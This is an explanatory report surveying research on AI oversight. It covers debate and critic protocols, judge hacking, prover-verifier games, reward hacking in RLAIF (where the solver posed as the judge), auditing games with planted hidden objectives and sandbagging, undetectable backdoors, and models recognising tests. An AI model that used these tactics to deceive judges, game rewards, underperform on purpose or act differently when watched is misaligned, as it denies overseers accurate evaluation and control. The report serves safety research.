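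The wrong solutions in this experiment were honest mistakes, and the critic wasn't trying to mislead the judge. The drop in false acceptances is therefore good evidence that a critic helps with ordinary errors, but much weaker evidence that it helps with deliberate deception.

### People with mistaken beliefs

In the story experiments, judges started with no opinion about the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who may already be wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one of the two statements in three short turns.

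People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study's 507 participants were split across five experiments, so each result is based on about 100 people on average.

The improvement is encouraging, but human judges still sided with the debater assigned the wrong answer 42.4% of the time. For a worst-case estimate, this figure matters more than the 16-point gain. The debater was a model that had only been told which side to argue, and the judges had no source text to check the claims against.

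*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Most of the model judges in Carro and colleagues' study did not benefit in the same way. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started out far more accurate than people, so they had less room to improve. Still, given the mixed results, a developer can't assume that a protocol that works with human judges will also work with model judges, or the other way round.

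Carro and colleagues also tried using several judges. A weighted vote raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest they achieved. Discussion among judges was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, so adding judges who talk to each other could sometimes help a lying debater.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

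Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. A debater assigned the wrong answer can win this way without good evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured how far a debater can do this with rhetoric alone.

The researchers generated 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known human bias. The rewritten arguments used jargon, greater length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case, but could not include invented facts. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty.

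The manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between verdicts when one side used it and when the other did, so moving the manipulation from the honest debater to the liar would raise the share of wrong verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

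Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, as a real debater could have.

But 8.6 points is an average over four fairly crude techniques. An adversary who could test many arguments on people and keep the best would probably do better.

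### How oversight fails as the capability gap grows

The judges in these experiments were usually only moderately weaker than the debaters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions and weaker models as judges. With standard debate, the judges were right only 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

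This rose to 62.1% with a protocol in which the models looked together for the source of their disagreement and could change their positions. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and say that a dishonest one would be a problem for both protocols, so the 62.1% is not an estimate of the worst case.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how success depends on the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, and give each a rating like those used in chess. If the ratings are E<sub>o</sub> and E<sub>a</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

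1 / (1 + 10^((E<sub>a</sub> − E<sub>o</sub>)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger side 91%. A model's rating in one of these games isn't the same as its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They modelled each game rating as a line that rises with general ability but stays flat where a model is too weak to play or can't get any better.

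In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the adversary. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges got higher ratings, but more capable debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters oppose each other, so greater ability helps both the honest debater and the dishonest one. Like Khan and colleagues' experiment, this one doesn't show what a strong dishonest debater could do against a weaker opponent.

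A developer might try to oversee a much stronger model in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary. The overseer then wins 91% of the time. If the adversary is 400 points more capable, the advantage is gone and the overseer wins 50% of the time.

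Adding one intermediate model halves the gap at each stage, so the overseer has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of success each time. The chance that both stages succeed is 58%. With a gap of 800 points, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time, and the best plan would use four stages and succeed 33% of the time. Adding stages helps, but in this example it doesn't fully offset the larger gap.

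Engels and colleagues used ratings from their experiments to estimate the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which one player hides their role), and 10.0% for finding flaws that another model had planted in code. These chances fall as the gap grows.

Even the debate result means oversight would fail almost half the time. The exact figures depend on a simple model and on games that are much easier to score than real oversight. The ratings also come from models that were only told to play the adversary, so a better adversary could make oversight fail more often.

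### Whether prompted liars come close to the worst case

Almost all the AI liars in these experiments were models that had only been told to defend a false answer, so they probably fall well short of the worst case. Developers train models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The models conceded less often when they were given better instructions or false answers that the story didn't clearly rule out. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to argue consistently, because otherwise the two might have drifted towards the same position.

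Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such results assume a model can imitate a dishonest AI reasonably well. The best reason to doubt this is Michael and colleagues' consultancy experiment, in which people fooled the judge about three times as often as GPT-4 did. Newer models may be much better liars than GPT-4, but a tester can't tell from a low false acceptance rate whether the judge is good or the liar is bad.

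Skilled people may not find the worst case either. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. Reading the transcripts doesn't settle this, because the reader would have to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum post about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger raised a related problem with letting models choose their side. A prompted model may defend what it believes, but it matters more whether that would still be its best strategy after training to be as convincing as possible. Finding this out probably requires training the debaters.

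Models prompted to lie also don't learn from their failures with a particular judge. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments and Liu and colleagues screened manipulated debates, which made their attacks partly adaptive, but both used model judges to choose the arguments and made only a few attempts. Most of the other tests resemble the fixed attacks that made many language model defences look secure before Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively.

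Using unskilled liars can also hide a difference between protocols. Michael and colleagues found that judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people did the arguing, but found no significant difference when GPT-4 did.

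## Training an adversary against the checker

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its successes and failures with a particular judge. The judge's verdict is the reward, so whenever the judge wrongly approves an output, the model gets slightly better at causing that mistake.

Suppose a model uses some misleading tactic in one reply out of 1,000, and each training step multiplies the odds of the tactic by 1.1. After 73 steps, the tactic appears in about half of the replies. A tester who read 100 replies from the prompted model before this training would probably not have seen it.

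Training a model to persuade a judge can help the judge if the model's opponent is trained to do the same. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories, and the judge became more accurate. Training consultant models to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve its accuracy.

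Making the judge more capable does not by itself prevent exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before deciding got high scores by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a model as judge, so an exploit learned from one judge can work on others.

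### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI alternated between training a checker and training its adversary. They wanted a strong model to write solutions that a weaker reader could reliably check. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that look correct, and the checker, called the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. A single language model played both provers, and a prompt set its role. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

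Each round of training had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning, taking both roles equally often, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones.

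Both models restarted from their initial weights each round. Only the mix of examples changed, so each new verifier learned from the solutions that had fooled its predecessors.

The prover's reward depended on its role. For each problem, it wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers shifted the verifier's scores so that the batch averaged zero. A solution with an adjusted score below zero earned −1. A solution above zero earned its adjusted score if the answer fitted the prover's role, and minus that score if it didn't. A sneaky solution with an adjusted score of 0.8 therefore earned 0.8 if its answer was wrong and −0.8 if it was right.

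Under this rule, a prover loses more reward for being unconvincing than for giving the wrong kind of answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave priority to the kind of answer, and it worked worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of looking for errors. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than guessing. If this explanation is right, training against an adversary is useful only while its work resembles honest work.

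The size of the verifier also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

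### Training steps as a measure of soundness

Nobody can test directly whether a verifier is sound, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how much training an adversary needs to fool it. They froze the verifier from each round, trained a new prover only to be sneaky, and counted the reinforcement learning steps until it found an exploit. They needed a new prover because the original sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful one, which might have slowed the sneaky prover down.

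The three attacks used different rewards. Two counted as successful once at least 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded any convincing solution, right or wrong, and counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

The attacks needed more steps to beat verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the attacks could still exploit the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

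This measure is useful for comparing verifiers that all fail eventually. An unlimited attack might succeed 100% of the time against two verifiers but take ten times as many steps against one as against the other. But the measured number is only an upper limit on the steps required, since a better method might need far fewer.

The threshold for success also hides some of the verifier's failures. If a sneaky prover could fool the verifier on one problem in ten, its average score would stay low and the attack would count as unsuccessful, but anyone who could choose the problem would have a working exploit. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete, and their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same family of models.

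### Human checkers and the cost in accuracy

The verifier was partly a stand-in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions. In the main study, 75 people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and the researchers collected 15,983 judgments.

Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions longer and much harder to check. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the study. The helpful prover's solutions instead became more accurate and easier to check over the rounds. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions.

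The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People found its flaws harder to spot in later rounds, which suggests that an exploit learned from a small verifier can also fool humans. But this comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have missed more flaws because they were tired. If they instead improved with practice, the pilot understates how much more deceptive the solutions became.

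Making solutions easy to check also reduced the prover's accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by dividing the work. They first trained a solver to get the correct answer, without constraining its style, and then froze it. A second model, the faithful translator, rewrote each solution so that a verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer and wrote a convincing argument for a different one.

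The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. In Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, accuracy was only 22.3%. That gap probably overstates the benefit of separating the roles, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may also have lowered its score. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second of the two rounds. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

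A faithful translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and it was wrong for 43% of the problems. A translator that made those wrong answers convincing would be dangerous, so the reward penalised it for doing so. Applying this penalty requires the true answer, and so does training the verifier in both games. For a task whose answers nobody knows, a developer would have to hope that what the models learned on known problems carries over.

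### Training both sides of a debate

Debate training can work without true answers, because the opponent's objections take their place. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means increasing the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better.

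The solver, Alice, was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation set. Alice's accuracy started slightly below this level but soon exceeded it.

In the debate version, Alice wrote a solution, a critic called Bob wrote a short reply, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. One model learned both roles. The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdict alone and with training her on the true answers. The debate and verdict-only versions used the true answers only for measurement.

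| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's quality during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. It raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, but its effect after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell while her reward kept rising. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that depends on stopping training at the right moment is much less useful.

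Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge classifies correctly, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

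The coefficient shows hacking more clearly than accuracy does. Suppose 750 of 1,000 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 700 of these and rejects 150 of the 250 wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice then learns to get almost everything accepted, the judge might accept 745 right solutions and reject only 10 wrong ones. Its accuracy would still be 75.5%, but the coefficient would drop to 0.12.

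In the transcripts of runs without an opponent, Alice did this by adding comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, who wasn't taking part. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in the debate runs, Alice didn't impersonate anyone, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

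Hacking carries over easily to new questions because the same trick can work on every one, whereas solving a new problem usually takes some new mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems much better than mathematical skill did. A model might therefore learn a widely useful exploit from even a small number of exploitable questions.

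The comparison has some limitations. It pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and included only one run with true answers. The statistical analysis also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point gain look more certain than it is. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Slower training might explain part of the delay in hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

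### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked this judge faster, and a single critique no longer protected it well. When Alice could answer Bob's critique, her accuracy rose to nearly what it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

The arguments got worse. Bob often bluffed, for instance by making up quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. The extra turn still improved the verdicts, perhaps because each side's claims gave the judge something specific to check.

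In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but training overrode the prompt, apparently because giving a right answer was the easier way to win. Her accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. The researchers call this a relatively mild stress test, since a prompted aim may be much easier to remove than a learned one.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

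The results above come from runs that limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the longer argument. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

A critic who always wins is as harmful as having no critic. If the judge accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, Alice's expected gain from being right is a − b. With acceptance rates of 80% and 30%, the gain is 0.5. If Alice has hacked the judge and the rates are 97% and 95%, the gain is only 0.02. If Bob has hacked the judge and the rates are 3% and 1%, the gain is also 0.02. In both hacked cases, Alice has almost no reason to solve the problem correctly.

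Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to the order of moves. He can fit his critique to the solution in front of him, while Alice has to write a solution that will stand up to any critique. Bob also gets no reward when the judge accepts a correct solution. In some runs, his prompt told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward overrode the prompt.

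The word limit prevented the collapse, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make Bob honest. He still quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language to sway the judge.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob only when the judge reached the correct verdict, whichever it was. Bob learned slowly, although a version that classified solutions directly learned reasonably well. Bob could therefore learn to recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

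### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that also trained both debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge, but had a more troubling result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, right or wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longest version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

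Alice can keep learning from a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Her reward for being right depends on a − b, not on a alone, where a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a right answer is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

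Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems than the other experiment, which left their solver and critic more to learn. In the other experiment, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think the researchers set this limit to make room for improvement. Easy problems may also encourage bluffing, because a critic rewarded for rejections has fewer real errors to report as solutions improve. The critic in that experiment could also speak last, and its output had no comparably tight limit.

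These are not opposite findings about debate, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked the judge until they restricted it.

 Without the word limit, both experiments would probably have shown the same problem.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the group sampled many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with the judge. On coding and formal proof tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic recovered most of the loss. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no further difference.

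This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a frozen critic was no better than none. The reason may be that Arcadia Alignment's method put too little pressure on the solver, as Arcadia also suggests. Selection only picks from what a model already writes, whereas long training can find tactics the model would almost never have tried. A frozen critic may be good enough until the solver learns to get past it. The test also covered only 28 questions.

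Training may not find the honest solution to a game, even if the game is well designed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of naming a flaw. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled on uninformative strategies. But the models had only a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

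### Varying the incentive to deceive

The solver in a debate earns its reward by winning, which it can do honestly. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that added a separate reward for deceiving the overseer and varied the strength of that reward.

The task came from Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the table it refers to. A language model with 7 billion parameters learned to give clues for a table of six good words and four bad ones. Its partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed before that.

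The overseer was a short program that estimated the score, and the researchers could give it a precise flaw. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A biased overseer considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. Both tended to overrate bad clues.

In the simplest of the three protocols, the overseer estimated the score directly. In consultancy, the model also listed the words its clue was meant to cover, and the overseer checked them. In the critique protocol, a second model learned to name bad words that the partner would guess too early, and the overseer checked its objections.

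The extra incentive depended on how far the flawed overseer's reward exceeded a flawless overseer's. The table gives the true scores without this incentive and with it at a strength of 0.75. The plain protocol scored 3.29 with a flawless overseer.

| Protocol | Negligent, no incentive | Negligent, 0.75 | Biased, no incentive | Biased, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
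| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critique | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

The three protocols looked about equally good without the incentive, but the plain protocol did far worse than the others with it, so ordinary training had hidden a large difference in robustness. The overseer's own scores showed little of the drop. In a milder version, where the overseer ignored only one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's estimate by only 0.05.

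The critic made up for the overseer's negligence by pointing to bad words the overseer had overlooked. It could not correct the overseer's bias, because a biased overseer misjudged a bad word even after the critic named it. The researchers built this difference into their simulation, so it illustrates how a critic can direct a judge's attention without improving its judgment, but it isn't a finding about real judges.

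The trained model did not find the worst case either. A simple search that sampled clues and picked the one with the highest reward brought the true score down to 1.16 against the biased overseer with critiques, compared with 2.40 for the trained model. The search may have been better at exploiting random quirks in the similarity measure. A tester who relied only on the trained adversary would have thought this protocol much safer than it was.

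### When a trained opponent helps

A trained critic strengthens a protocol when pointing out real errors is its easiest way to win. As Elasky and colleagues found for untrained critics, the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Training can make the critic better at recognising errors, but it also rewards any objection that sounds convincing enough.

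The harm a dishonest critic does depends on which part of the debate the developer uses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use only Alice's first answer after training, so they can accept Bob lying as long as her answers improve. If a company instead uses the whole debate to decide which code to accept, the protocol fails each time Bob persuades the judge to reject a correct program.

Developers can watch for both kinds of hacking by including some problems with known answers and tracking a and b separately. If b rises, the solver is getting more wrong answers accepted, and if a falls, the critic is getting more right answers rejected.

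Good results on these problems would still not give the worst-case failure rate. Alice could usually win by being right, so her training did little to expose the judge's remaining weaknesses. A stricter test would be to freeze the finished critic and judge, then train a new Alice that earns a reward only when the judge accepts a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers similarly, but Kenton and colleagues left learned misbehaviour to future work.

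## What adversarial search misses

When a search finds no failure, either the system has no failure of the kind sought or the search missed one. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell which. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model, give the model to testers who don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it.

### Planted faults

Anthropic organised an early exercise of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is encouraging, but four attempts on a single model are too few to estimate a detection rate.

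Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models.

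The tester was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Even under this lenient rule, the agent succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular fault. Chatting alone revealed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it revealed a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the search helps with faults it finds occasionally, but 16 runs produce up to 160 guesses, and someone then has to work out which are right.

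False alarms matter as well as missed faults, because a tester who called every model faulty would never miss one. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, a red team prepared five models, of which two were password-locked to underperform on certain tests and three were harmless. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as using double negatives, that looked suspicious but did not affect their scores.

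The testers first spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being able to train them. They classified only one correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, they caught the model they had missed but got only two of five right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Similar methods had mostly worked in a practice game where the red team made little effort, so a detection rate depends on the skill of whoever planted the faults as well as that of the testers.

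### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that emerges during ordinary training could be more diffuse.

Models trained to underperform may be harder to detect than models that decide to underperform for their own reasons. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that made the decision itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt when testers tried to stop it.

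In AuditBench, the training method alone had a large effect. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. Nobody knows which of these, if either, is closer to a natural fault, so it would be a mistake to apply one detection rate from the benchmark to a new model.

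Developers occasionally discover that a search missed a naturally occurring fault. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan, which relied on a search by an AI agent, missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

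Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents again, but no others of similar severity. Checking whether a search finds known cases tests it in much the same way as checking whether it finds planted ones, though the test is easier when the searchers already know what the cases look like.

### A fault that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have faults that no practical search can find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's answer. The company can get any application approved by slightly altering details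 such as the last digits of the requested amount.

One way to build this uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can produce a short code, the signature, for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible. In outline, the backdoor works like this:

1. The company creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one.
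2. It adds a component to the trained model that treats some minor digits of each application as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the model reverses that answer.

To find an input on which this model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. If that means guessing one value out of 2¹²⁸, a tester who made a billion guesses a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in 10¹⁹ of succeeding. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, so the bank couldn't protect itself by blocking those it had found.

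If the adversary set includes the company, the worst-case failure rate is close to 100%, and the search gap is almost as large. If it includes only people without the key, the backdoor barely changes the worst case. A tester therefore has to decide whether to trust whoever trained the model.

The signature construction hides the backdoor only from testers with black-box access. Someone reading the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from testers who have the weights and the training data. To plant one, the dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs for these backdoors cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and do not extend to large language models. All the results assume that testers have limited computing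 power and that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is widely believed but unproved.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can't provide this protection. The attacker adds training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the attacker's chosen response. If the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from these examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

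Neither result settles how hard natural faults are to find. Someone has to build Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors around a secret, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce anything similar. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence about faults nobody planted, though it does rule out a general-purpose test that would find every fault in every model. A tester needs examples of a trigger to learn it, and has none for an unknown fault, so Kaneko's argument does not show that a tester can learn whatever a model learns from data.

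A developer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the input, as in randomised smoothing, can disrupt the trigger if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise in advance can design a trigger to withstand it. Further training is less dependable, because the backdoor based on digital signatures can survive it.

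### Models that recognise tests

A search can reach the right kind of situation and still miss a fault if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on this in December with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

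A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

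Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Models may also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found internal signals in all of them that distinguished test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly.

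A model can recognise a test only from cues in its input, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If all the test inputs contain such cues, good behaviour on them is weak evidence of how the model will behave on inputs without cues, however many tests the developer runs.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in real use will be 5%.

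Adversarial tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Even so, an attacker who can reproduce the test input will get the same failure.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. The researchers think greater situational awareness probably caused part of this drop. But o3 mentioned being tested only 4.5% of the time after the training, up from 2.3%, so awareness that it put into words can't explain much of the improvement.

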